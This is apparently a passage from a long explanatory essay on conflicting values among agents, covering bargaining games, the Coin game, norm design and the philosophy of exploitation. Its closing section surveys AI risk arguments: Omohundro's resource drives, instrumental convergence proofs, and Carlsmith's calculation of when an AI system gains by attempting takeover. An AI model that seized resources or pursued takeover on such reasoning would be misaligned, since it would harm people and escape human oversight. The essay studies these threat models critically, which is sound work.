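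Rosenschein and Zlotkin's examples use colored blocks on a table with numbered slots. Picking up a block costs 1, as does putting it down. A white block starts in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2. The table below assumes that each goal is worth 5.

| First agent's goal | Second agent's goal | Cost alone | Cost together | Encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White alone in slot 2 | Black alone in slot 1 | 4 each | 2 and 2 | Cooperative |
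| White in slot 2, on top of another block | Black in slot 1, on top of another block | 2 each | 2 and 6 | Compromise |
| White on top of black in slot 2 | Black on top of white in slot 1 | 2 each | Impossible | Conflict |

In the first case, an agent working alone has to move the other block out of the way, whereas two agents can lift both blocks at once and swap them. In the second, an agent working alone simply puts its block on top of the other one. Two agents can't both do this, so they have to put two gray blocks from slot 3 underneath, which brings the total cost to 8. The goals are worth 10 together, which is more than the cost. But if one agent's goal is worth only 2, the cost of working alone, the goals are worth 7 together, which is less than the cost, so both agents are compromising.

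If the gray blocks start underneath the white and black ones, the agents can lift their blocks, swap them and put them down at a cost of 2 each, the same as working alone. The encounter then passes the test for cooperation, although the agents' goals and what they are worth haven't changed. If the gray blocks are back in slot 3 and each goal is worth only 3, the agents can't cover the cost of 8, and the encounter is a conflict even though a state that satisfies both of them exists.

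Agents whose goals can't both be achieved may still have some work in common. In another example, two agents want the same block in different slots, and both also want to reverse a stack of two other blocks. Each goal is worth 12 to its agent, but only if all of it is achieved, and would cost one agent 10 to achieve alone. If they toss a coin at the start to decide whose goal to pursue, each can expect ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss the coin, the winner's remaining cost is only 2. Each can then expect ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3.

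### The shared and opposed parts of a game

The same mixture exists in any game with two players, and we can separate the two parts exactly. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, do this by splitting each pair of payoffs (a, b) into an average and a difference:

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

The first part is a common-payoff game and the second is a zero-sum game. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the split looks like this:

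| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only the column player defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Only the row player defects | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the players had only the shared part, both would cooperate. A player who defected would lose 0.5 if the other cooperated and 1.5 if the other defected. In the opposed part, a player gains 2.5 by defecting, whatever the other does. The gain is larger than the loss in both cases, so each player defects in the full game.

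The split also explains the correlation of −0.69 between the players' payoffs. Across the four outcomes, the shared part has a variance of 0.5625 and the opposed part has a variance of 3.125. When both players' payoffs have the same variance, as they do here, the correlation is the shared variance minus the opposed variance, divided by their sum, or −2.5625/3.6875 ≈ −0.69. A negative correlation therefore means the opposed part varies more than the shared part.

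Kalai and Kalai use the split to say what two players should get if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. They add the best payoff in the shared part to what each player can guarantee in the opposed part. For the prisoner's dilemma, this is 3 + 0 = 3 each. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. Their highest total is $680, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport. Half of this is $340, and the first vendor can guarantee a gain of $100 in the opposed part, so the first should get $340 + $100 = $440 and the second $340 - $100 = $240. The first vendor therefore makes $600 at the beach and pays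 $160 to the second, who makes $80 at the airport.

Both vendors want money, and they conflict because of where the customers are. The split works only if their payoffs are on a common scale, so Kalai and Kalai measure payoffs in money and assume that a dollar is worth the same to both players. In a longer version, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), they add that the split works for any number of players, but that their solution needs exactly two, because the zero-sum part has a standard solution only for two players.

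### The Coin game

Researchers often use the Coin game to test whether learning agents can cooperate. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid. A red or blue coin appears at a random place, and another appears when an agent takes it. Taking any coin earns an agent 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points.

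Both agents want points for themselves, and the red agent gains 1 by taking a coin of either color. Taking a red coin passes Luo's test because the blue agent loses nothing, but taking a blue coin fails because the blue agent loses 2.

Kalai and Kalai's split separates these cases less neatly. Taking a coin of one's own color has a shared part of 0.5 each and an opposed part of 0.5 and −0.5. Taking the other's coin has a shared part of −0.5 each and an opposed part of 1.5 and −1.5. Even the harmless action has an opposed part, because the opposed part measures how far one agent comes out ahead of the other, and here one agent gets a point and the other doesn't.

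To treat the whole game as a prisoner's dilemma, we can say that an agent cooperates if it takes only coins of its own color and defects if it takes any coin. Altmann and colleagues assume that somebody takes a coin at every step, and that two agents who both want a coin are equally likely to get it. They calculate four payoffs:

- **Both cooperate:** half the coins are an agent's own color, so it gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5.
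- **Both defect:** an agent is equally likely to take its own coin, take the other's coin, lose its own coin, or see the other agent take a coin of that agent's own color. It gets ¼ × (1 + 1 − 2 + 0) = 0.
- **One defects:** the defector gets all the coins of its own color and half of the other's, which comes to 1 + ½ × (1 + 0) = 1.5.
- **The other cooperates:** the exploited agent gets half the coins of its own color and loses 2 for each of the rest, which comes to ½ × (1 − 2) = −0.5.

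Since 1.5 > 0.5 > 0 > −0.5, the payoffs are in the right order for a prisoner's dilemma. But the first two are averages per coin, while the last two are totals for two coins, one of each color. If we count everything per coin, the defector gets 0.75 and the exploited agent −0.25:

| Coin game, points per coin | Own color only | Any coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Own color only** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 |
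| **Any coin** | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

The order of the payoffs is the same, and defecting now gains 0.25 whatever the other agent does. The correction matters when the agents play repeatedly. Two agents who took turns exploiting each other would average (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 with the published numbers, as much as if they always cooperated, but only 0.25 with the corrected numbers.

We can change the conflict by changing the rules, even though the agents want points in every version. If each agent could reach only coins of its own color, neither could defect. If we instead let them take any coin but remove the penalty of 2, every coin brings one point to somebody, so the game is constant-sum. Each pickup would still pass Luo's test, because the other agent loses no points it already had, only the chance of a coin, which the test doesn't count. Any penalty above zero turns the game back into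 a prisoner's dilemma.

Altmann and colleagues change the rewards instead. In their method, DRIVE, agents report their rewards to one another and exchange the differences, so when one agent exploits a cooperator, the two end up with each other's payoffs. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does. In the two-player Coin game, agents using DRIVE or MATE, an older method with fixed payments, took the highest share of coins of their own color. When the experimenters changed the size of the rewards during training, MATE did much worse, while DRIVE mostly kept working. But DRIVE relies on honest reports, and an exploiter who doesn't report its reward can keep it. It is also debatable whether changing the rewards changes the agents' situation or their values, since a learning agent learns to pursue rewards.

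### Choosing norms to suit several values

A designer who can't change what agents want may still be able to change the rules they act under. Sierra and colleagues treat a norm as a restriction on which transitions can happen and measure how well it fits a value. They give each transition a number from −1 to 1 for how much an agent prefers the new state to the old one, judged by that value. The norm's alignment with the value is the average of these numbers over all the transitions that can occur under the norm.

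The agents' strategies also affect the result. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) therefore holds the norms fixed and adapts two ideas from game theory. An alignment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's payoff is its alignment with its own value. A set of strategies has Pareto optimal alignment if no other set would improve one agent's alignment without reducing another's.

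They try this on ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0. A player may value personal gain, which depends on the payoff in each round, or equality, which depends on how close the players' total winnings are. In the first experiment, each player cooperates with some fixed probability. If both value equality, any pair of equal probabilities is an equilibrium, because each player only wants to match the other. If at least one values gain, both always defect. This is not Pareto optimal even when the other player values equality, because if both always cooperated, the player who values gain would do better and their total winnings would still be equal.

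In the second experiment, one player can respond to the previous round, for example by copying the other's last move (tit-for-tat). The other player still cooperates with a fixed probability.

| Responsive player values | Other player values | Equilibrium | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Cooperation | Yes |
| Equality | Gain | Cooperation | Yes |
| Gain | Equality | Defection | No |
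| Gain | Gain | Defection | No |

The middle two rows contain the same pair of values. The players end up cooperating if the one who values equality can respond, and defecting if the one who values gain can. This is good evidence that conflict depends on the situation, though it comes from only one small game with a handful of strategies. Montes and Sierra also count tit-for-tat against constant defection as an equilibrium when both players value gain, which is doubtful because they report that a player facing tit-for-tat gains more by cooperating more often. The responsive player's other defecting strategy, which cooperates only after both have cooperated, does give an equilibrium.

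Montes and Sierra leave norms such as fines to later work, but a fine would help here. A player in their game always gains 3 by defecting, so a fine of 4 makes cooperation the better choice for anyone who values gain. A partner who values equality will then cooperate too. With the fine, the two values that led to constant defection in the first experiment lead to constant cooperation, so nobody pays it.

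In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra choose norms automatically by adjusting numbers in the rules to promote particular values. Their 2022 paper on optimally aligned norms also calculates each norm's Shapley value, a standard way to divide the credit for a joint result among the things that contributed to it. This could help a designer decide which rules to keep. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extends the approach to groups of agents with different values, and optimizes for all the values at once, whether or not they are compatible. When values are incompatible, a designer may still have to decide how much of one to give up for another.

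The right norm also depends on what the agents want. Suppose the players in Montes and Sierra's game dislike each other, and each tries to maximize their own winnings minus the other's. Defecting against a cooperator now puts a player 9 ahead, while cooperating would leave them level. A fine of 4 won't stop them from defecting, because it would have to be more than 9.

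## Whether someone can be exploited without any conflict of values

Some buyers in a marketplace might complain of exploitation even if no seller gained from a buyer's loss. Luo's definition of opportunism requires a victim who loses without knowing it, but many philosophers think a deal can exploit one side even when both benefit and nothing is hidden from either.

Suppose a thirsty walker reaches a well in dry country with nothing to drink from. The only other person there is selling an undamaged cup that cost the seller $2. The walker would normally pay at most $4 for it, but thirst has raised that to $10, and both of them know this. The seller asks for $9, and the walker pays it. The seller gains 9 − 2 = $7, and the walker gains 10 − 9 = $1.

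Moral philosophers generally use "exploiting someone" to mean taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) contrasts this with a chess player exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defense, which nobody condemns. Philosophers write less about exploitation that harms its victims, because the harm, or the force or fraud behind it, already explains what is wrong. The walker's case is harder because the walker agreed to the deal and gained from it.

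### Better off than what?

Whether the walker gains or loses depends on what we compare the sale with.

| The $9 sale compared with | Seller | Walker | Does the seller gain while the walker loses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | +$7 | +$1 | No |
| The best other offer the seller could make without a loss ($2) | +$7 | −$7 | Yes |
| A price that splits the gains equally ($6) | +$3 | −$3 | Yes |
| The usual price in town ($3) | +$6 | −$6 | Yes |

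Luo's definition of compatibility uses the first comparison, because it compares the state just before an action with the state just after. Under this definition, there is no conflict here or at any other price between $2 and $10. If we give the walker a ranked list of values instead of a dollar figure, with "has something to drink from" at the top, the sale would be compatible at any price, even $9,000.

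Comparing the sale with the best other offer is a much stricter test. The seller could have asked for $2 and broken even, so the walker is $7 worse off than they might have been. But by this standard every profitable sale harms the buyer, even one at $3. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of alignment instead places the seller's choice on a scale from 0 to 1. If the possible prices run from $2 to $10, asking for $9 scores 1/8 and asking for $3 scores 7/8.

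The last two rows compare the sale with a sale at a fair price, but each uses a different fair price. Changing the price only moves money from one person to the other, so any sale above the fair price makes the seller better off and the walker worse off by the same amount. Whether the walker counts as worse off therefore depends on which price is fair.

*Exploitation* (Vrousalis 2017) gives a larger example. Two people live on common land and produce 5 units each. One of them fences off the land and hires the other, who works all day and gets 6, while the new owner does no work and gets 100. They could have split the total and had 53 each. The worker is better off than before the fence went up, yet the arrangement looks exploitative. Vrousalis says that we need an independent reason, such as fairness, rights or freedom from domination, to measure harm from a baseline of 53 instead of 5. That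 reason then explains what is wrong.

According to Alan Wertheimer, who wrote one of the standard books on exploitation, it probably makes little moral difference whether we say the walker is worse off than they should be or has been helped less than they should be. That seems right, but the choice of baseline matters when a marketplace checks sales by formula. A formula with a no-sale baseline will approve the sale, while one with a fair-price baseline will flag it.

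### The price as the problem

Thomas Aquinas took the just price of a thing to be roughly its market price, so a seller with a temporary monopoly, like the one at the well, could charge an unjust price. John Locke later took a similar view. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in a port with plenty, because that was the going rate there, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100.

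The walker's thirst raises the actual price and also the price that would split the gains equally, which is another price that sounds fair. The equal-split price is $6 at the well, but it would be $3 for a walker who wasn't thirsty and would pay at most $4. In a more extreme example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water and values staying alive at $1 million. The hiker gets 99.9% of the total gain, so if exploiting someone means taking the larger share, the hiker is exploiting the seller.

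Wertheimer's own proposal is the price a good would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, with equal information and no undue pressure on anyone. At the well, this might be the town price of $3 plus something for the trouble of carrying cups into the desert. This standard explains why $9 seems too much without making the hiker an exploiter.

However, unequal information and pressure are often harmless. Professors make a living from knowing more than their students, and someone who has forgotten their lunch will pay more for a sandwich without being wronged. Richard points out in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenders of low wages have also found it useful to define exploitation as a price that only a defective market would produce. Under that definition, a miserable wage in a competitive labor market isn't exploitation.

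### Using someone's weakness

Robert Goodin and Allen Wood care less about the price than about how the seller got it. They think exploitation consists in using another person's vulnerability for one's own gain. Goodin thinks this holds however the person became vulnerable, so it doesn't matter whether the walker lost a cup or foolishly left it at home.

Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) object to Wood's version with the case of a desert café that charges thirsty walkers about what other customers pay for water, far less than the walkers would be willing to pay. The café profits from their thirst, so on Wood's account it exploits them, but this seems incorrect. Mikhail Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* combines vulnerability with price, arguing that we must not extract excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. By this standard the seller at the well acts wrongly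 and the café does not, though we still need to know how much is excessive.

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder describe exploitation as a kind of disrespect, in which someone treats another person's unmet basic needs as a chance for profit. In their view, anyone who trades with a person in need should make sure that person gets enough from the deal. This works fairly well for wages but is hard to apply to small purchases, because nobody could say how much of a fruit seller's rent the price of one apple should cover. It also doesn't explain how a rich man could exploit another rich man by buying his yacht for far too little.

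Vrousalis thinks that exploiters profit by dominating people, and that an unfair price is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. In his main example, a person is stuck in a pit and a passer-by could easily pull them out, but offers to do so only in return for a million euros or a contract to work in a sweatshop. We can tell that this is exploitation without knowing how wealth is distributed in their society. For Vrousalis, the important point is that the person in the pit acts because of the passer-by's power over them. A doctor also has power over patients, but a good doctor helps them act for a reason of their own, their health.

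Richard Arneson replies that using people's weaknesses for profit is not wrong unless the terms are also unfair, and the café is good evidence for this. But domination can give someone a complaint even when the price doesn't. If the seller at the well lowered the price to $3 but made the walker beg for the cup, the walker would still have a complaint about being made to beg.

Knowledge matters in some of these accounts, but in a different way from Luo's. Benjamin Ferguson argues that an exploiter must gain unfairly and also believe, or negligently fail to believe, that the gain wrongs the other person. Without the condition about belief, almost everyone would be an exploiter, because few trades happen at exactly the fair price and usually neither side can tell who got the better deal. What the victim knows is irrelevant, so the walker's perfect understanding of the sale is no defense for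 the seller.

### Exploitation without a bad deal

All of these accounts can apply to a single transaction, but exploitation can also be structural, meaning that laws or institutions unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticizes applied philosophers for often defining exploitation so narrowly that structural injustice becomes irrelevant.

John Roemer tests for this kind of exploitation by considering what would happen if a group left society with its equal share of the wealth. Suppose one family owns the only well in a village and everybody else works for the family in return for water. If the others could leave with their share of the well, they would be better off and the family worse off, so by this part of the test the family exploits them. Each exchange of work for water may still be compatible, because the family already owns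 the well when the exchange begins.

Roemer had to add to his test that the exploiting group must dominate the other, and a story by Jon Elster shows why. A puritan group works hard only because it enjoys watching a lazy group that it believes is damned. The lazy group works even less than it otherwise would because it finds the puritans' lives repulsive and blames their long hours. The lazy group would be better off on its own and the puritans would be worse off, but it is odd to call the puritans exploiters merely for watching the lazy group. Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of domination, so his test is incomplete.

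Hillel Steiner connects structure to single deals more directly, holding that a buyer is exploited only if an earlier injustice made the buyer's terms worse and the seller's better. On this view, the $9 sale is exploitation if somebody stole the walker's cup the night before, but not if the walker forgot to pack one. Matt Zwolinski objects that an earlier injustice is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploitation. He argues that a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after arson profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone, and that a rescuer who demands everything a stranded hiker owns exploits the hiker even if the hiker is stranded through poor planning.

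### Can a deal be worse than no deal?

The seller at the well could have kept the cup, and most people would say the seller had a right to, assuming the walker was uncomfortable rather than dying. But then the walker would have gained nothing instead of $1. This leads to Wertheimer's non-worseness claim. If one party has a right not to deal with the other, and the deal benefits both, both consent to it, and it harms nobody else, then making the deal can't be worse than making none.

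The claim has awkward consequences. We blame people who sell generators at inflated prices after a hurricane, but not the far larger number who stay home and sell none. *Exploitation, Social Justice* cites the economist Joan Robinson's remark that workers whom capitalists exploit are miserable, but far less so than people whom nobody bothers to exploit.

Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, sets out the puzzle with the case of Bob, who needs $1,000 to save his eyesight. You could give him the money, but instead you offer it in return for 100 days in your sweatshop, 16 hours a day without breaks. Bob would gladly accept. Four statements about this all seem true, but they can't all be:

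- It is wrong to hire Bob on these terms.
- It is permissible to keep your $1,000.
- If one option is wrong and another is permissible, you should choose the permissible one over the wrong one.
- It is not the case that you should keep the money rather than hire Bob.

People who accept the non-worseness claim can reject the first statement. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, rejects the second. Bob's work is worth far more than $1,000, so you could offer him shorter hours in decent conditions and break even. In Horton's view, it is wrong not to spare someone a serious harm when doing so would make nobody worse off and break no other moral rule. At the well, the seller could sell the cup for $2. On this view, if the walker's thirst is serious enough, refusing to sell is wrong, just as overcharging is, and neglect is worse than we thought.

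Muñoz objects that a break-even deal isn't always possible. Many foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they don't find a new employer within two weeks of quitting. It is far from clear what policy would let the government break even, or whether it could pass, but the present arrangement still looks exploitative.

Muñoz gives up the third statement instead. Whether an act is permissible depends on the moral reasons for it and also on our prerogatives, which are permissions to avoid certain sacrifices. You may keep your money because giving it away is costly, but this doesn't mean that you may help Bob in any way you like. So hiring him on bad terms can be wrong, even though keeping the money would be no better.

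The fourth statement is open to doubt too. In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit (1996) considers someone who can save either one or both of a stranger's arms, making the same great sacrifice either way. Parfit finds it plausible that saving only one arm would be wrong, and worse than saving neither, although it might be heroic if saving both were impossible. Whether one choice is worse than another can therefore depend on what else was possible, which supports comparing the $9 sale with the seller's other possible offers. But the stranger would surely rather keep one arm than lose both, and the walker would rather pay $9 than go thirsty.

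Of these replies, Muñoz's requires us to give up the least, since it doesn't create a general duty to trade. It shows only that mutually beneficial exploitation could consistently be wrong. Giving up the profit would also be a sacrifice for the sweatshop owner, and Muñoz admits that we need a deeper account of why nobody has a prerogative to keep such a profit.

Even if the sale at the well is wrong, banning it would leave the walker with nothing to drink from. Wertheimer suggests that restricting a monopolist may still help. If a rule capped the price at $6, the seller would make $4 and would presumably sell. A cap below the seller's $2 cost would end the sale, and in a competitive market, where sellers have no profit to spare, even a moderate cap could stop sales.

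### What consent can excuse

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, defends deals like this one differently. He assumes that unfair terms are wrong in themselves, but argues that valid consent removes the wrong. He once considered offering a neighbor an old smartwatch for $20 when it would have sold for about $75, but gave it to her instead. She would have done nothing wrong by paying $75 or by accepting a gift, so he doesn't see why paying a price in between would be wrong.

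One answer is that someone who sells a watch cheaply as a favor doesn't want more for it, whereas the walker wanted to pay less. Ferguson replies that the other party often can't see such attitudes, so whether they did wrong would depend on luck. That is a reasonable reply about the watch sale between neighbors, but it doesn't help the seller at the well, who knows the walker isn't doing anyone a favor.

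Ferguson accepts that fraud, coercion and pressure that impairs judgment make consent invalid. The seller hasn't lied and the walker is thinking clearly, so only coercion could invalidate the walker's consent. Ferguson understands coercion as a threat to do something impermissible. If the walker would die without the cup, the seller has a duty to help, so threatening to keep it is coercion. If the walker is only uncomfortable, the seller may refuse to sell, so the walker's consent is valid. On this view, the same sale at the same price can be wrong or permissible depending on how thirsty the walker is.

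### Harm that the victim can see

Robbery at gunpoint is not opportunism, because the victim knows what is happening. Vrousalis doesn't think it is exploitation either. Slavery is one of the clearest cases of exploitation, but it isn't opportunism, because slaves know they are losing. A marketplace that checked only for opportunism would miss both robbery and slavery.

The compatibility test detects the conflict in threats, provided that we apply it to the right action. Suppose a robber threatens to shoot and the victim hands over a purse. If we treat the victim as the actor, the victim loses and the robber gains, which Luo's test counts as compatible, like a gift. If we compare the result with being shot, even the victim gains. We have to treat the threat and the handover as a single action by the robber, and compare the result with the situation before the threat.

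### When the seller creates the desire

Suppose the owner of the cracked cup can't find anyone who wants an ornament. The owner shows the drinker the crack, then spends a month persuading them that cracked cups are elegant and that owning one matters more than having something to drink from. The drinker comes to agree and pays $9. The drinker is now in the same position as a buyer who wanted an ornament all along, so the sale is compatible.

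If the cup was worth $1 to the drinker before the campaign and $10 afterwards, the drinker gains $1 from the sale by their new values and loses $8 by their old ones. Luo's model offers no way to choose between the two valuations, because actions in it change the state of the world but not anyone's value system. The campaign also passes the test, since it moves neither the cup nor the money.

Judging the sale by the drinker's old values would make a music teacher who gets a child to love the violin, and later sells them one, look just as bad. Ferguson's conditions for valid consent separate some of these cases. The drinker's consent is invalid if the campaign was misleading or produced something like an irresistible addiction, but it would still be valid if the campaign was honest and patient.

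Vrousalis's story of Charlotte and Werther suggests that this isn't enough. Charlotte gives Werther everything she has in order to impress him. He doesn't love her, but he enjoys the attention and keeps the gifts. Vrousalis considers her exploited, although her consent is free, rational and informed. Werther didn't even cause her feelings, whereas the owner of the cup created the drinker's desire in order to profit from it. One possible test is whether the drinker would still want the cup after learning that the campaign was a way to get rid of damaged stock. The young violinist would probably keep the violin. But a thorough enough campaign could also make the drinker indifferent to its purpose.

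### How much compatibility rules out

Compatibility rules out exploitation that leaves the victim worse off than before by their own most important values, whether or not the exploiter hides it. This covers the cracked cup and slavery, as long as we count all the steps as one action. Compatibility doesn't rule out an unfair share of the gains, profiting from someone's weakness, domination, unjust ownership, or a desire the seller created. If any of these is enough for exploitation, as most philosophers who write about the subject believe, people can be exploited without any conflict in Luo's sense.

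Luo's theorem is about opportunism, so this isn't an error in it. A marketplace can also apply the narrow test without deciding what a fair price is, a question philosophers have not settled since Aquinas. Refusing every deal that might be unfair would hurt buyers like the walker, who have nothing better available. But a marketplace that has checked its sales for compatibility should promise only that those sales don't leave buyers worse off than before. To find overpriced cups, it would have to compare what sellers charge desperate customers with what they charge everyone else.

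## Whether scarcity makes different values rival, and what bargaining can restore

Suppose the stamp collector wants as many stamps as possible, the gardener wants as many roses as possible, and both have the means to pursue them. Stamps take paper, ink and vaults, while roses take land and water. The two aims are still unrelated, but they now compete for land, because the gardener can't plant roses where the collector builds a vault.

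If large wants and limited resources always bring agents with different values into conflict, then compatible values stay compatible only until resources run short. People who study the risks of advanced AI have worked out this argument in the most detail, because they expect machines that have unusual aims and are very capable of pursuing them.

### Why unrelated aims need the same things

Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot whose only goal is to play chess will try to get resources with no concern for other people's safety, unless its designers take special care. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists the ways such a system might get resources that belong to others: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Much of the disagreement is about when an agent would trade rather than use the other methods.

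Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists time, space, matter and free energy as resources that can serve almost any goal.

*Instrumental convergence* supports the thesis with a thought experiment. A very capable player is about to start an extremely complicated game and must first choose whether to keep the option of gathering more resources later or give it up for good. We can guess that the player will keep the option, even without knowing the rules, because keeping it doesn't oblige the player to use it. But for the same reason, we can't infer from this guess how much the player will gather, or from whom.

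To get from useful resources to a conflict between two agents, we need four premises:

1. More resources always serve each agent's aim better.
2. The same resources serve both aims.
3. There is not enough for both, and one agent's use excludes the other's.
4. At least one agent can take more at a cost below the benefit, and nothing else it values stops it.

The first three premises make the agents' interests opposed, and the fourth gives one agent a reason to act. Luo's test detects only part of this rivalry. Knocking down the collector's vault to plant roses fails the test, but fencing off an unclaimed field passes, even though both agents wanted it, because the collector loses nothing they already had.

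*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a version of the argument for a universe made of separate regions. In its simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can permanently destroy any bit to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose an agent cares about a region that starts as 0000 and is indifferent to another that starts as 1011. If it leaves the second region alone, at best it can burn two bits of the first and use the energy to set the other two to 1. If it burns all four bits of the second region, it can set all four bits of the first to 1. It therefore burns the second region, even though it has no hostility toward anyone who lives there.

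An agent that cares only a little about the second region will still strip it, because doing so brings two extra 1s in the first region and loses at most four in the second. By one of the paper's theorems, the agent will take resources from the second region if it values a 1 there less than half as much as a 1 in the first. An agent that cares more will set many of the second region's bits to 1 and burn the rest, which doesn't help inhabitants who liked 1011.

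Nobody in this universe resists or offers a trade, so the theorems describe what an agent would do if it could take things freely. They also assume an agent that maximizes a single score. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the fact that something would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, much less that it will do so at everyone else's expense.

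Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that an AI system can understand more than the literal wording of its goal. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, since the model only had to answer a question.

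Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more modest version of the thesis. He treats an unknown agent's preferences as if they were drawn at random, without favoring any outcome. If one door lets the agent choose between two outcomes and another leads to a single different outcome, the agent's favorite of the three is behind the first door with probability 2/3. With 99 outcomes behind the first door and one behind the second, the probability is 99%. But if one door offers a boat or a bicycle and the other a piano or a horse, neither gives more power, and we can't predict the choice without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

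### When a small difference matters a lot

We might expect two agents with nearly the same values to get along better than the collector and the gardener, who want very different things. In the housing example, Ben got half of his best possible gain when Ann chose for herself, even though their weights were 60 degrees apart. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the fear that this kind of overlap disappears when the person choosing becomes extremely powerful. Value fragility is the claim that if two agents' considered values differ slightly, a future that one optimizes very intensely will by default be worth little to the other.

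Whether this is true depends partly on how values combine. Suppose Ben cares equally about ten things, Ann cares about only nine of them, and Ann has 100 units to spend. She divides them equally among her nine and spends nothing on the tenth. If Ben's total is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, he gets 30, about 5% less than the 31.6 he would have got by dividing the units himself. If his total is instead the product of the ten amounts, because a future missing any one of them is worthless to him, he gets zero, even though the difference between his list and Ann's is the same.

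Carlsmith gives other exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be happy in a world run by someone who wants as many as possible, though not the other way round. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer. An agent can also be nice, meaning it cares to some extent how things go by another agent's values. Carlsmith thinks even modest niceness can make value fragility false, especially if the other agent doesn't need much.

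He also separates value fragility from the claim that an AI system would try to take over the world. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the system, a failed one is worth 0, and a world run by humans is worth b. If the system doesn't object to the methods, it gains by trying whenever its chance of success is above b%.

| Value to the system of a human-run world | Chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile |
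|---|---|
| 99 | Above 99% |
| 50 | Above 50% |
| 5 | Above 5% |

If takeover has a 99.9% chance of success, the system gains by trying in every row, including the one where its values are almost the same as ours. Value fragility then affects how much we dislike the result, but not whether the system tries. If takeover is difficult, fragility also affects whether the system tries, because it determines how much the system would dislike a future that humans had optimized for themselves. A system in the bottom row would attempt takeover even with a low chance of success. We can make the attempt less attractive by giving the system more of what it wants without a takeover, provided it believes that we will keep our word.

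### Limited and unlimited wants

The collector and the gardener became rivals because each always wanted more. Suppose instead that two agents are dividing 100 units, and each has no use for more than 30. The table compares them with two agents whose utility rises by the same amount with every unit.

| Division | Wants met, if each wants 30 | Wants met, if each wants all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% |
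| 70 and 30 | 100% and 100% | 70% and 30% |
| 80 and 20 | 100% and 67% | 80% and 20% |
| A fight for everything, with equal chances | 50% and 50% on average | 50% and 50% on average |

The first pair need only 60 units between them, so neither has any reason to fight over the other 40. The second pair are in a constant-sum game, but they have no reason to fight either. An equal split gives each 50 units, which is also what each could expect from an even chance of winning everything. If fighting would destroy 10 units, each could expect only 45, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 45.

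Some agents would rather fight than split the resources. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If 100 units are at stake, half of them are worth 50² = 2,500 to this agent, while an even chance of getting all of them is worth ½ × 100² = 5,000. It would give up that chance only for a guaranteed 71 units or more, and two such agents can't both have 71. They could still toss a coin for the whole amount and avoid the losses from fighting, if the loser would accept the result. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

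The argument from scarcity depends heavily on its first premise. Many human wants have a limit. Tomasik's examples include egoists who would be satisfied with one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten for backup, and people who only want humanity to survive. Satisfying either group would take only a small part of a galaxy's resources.

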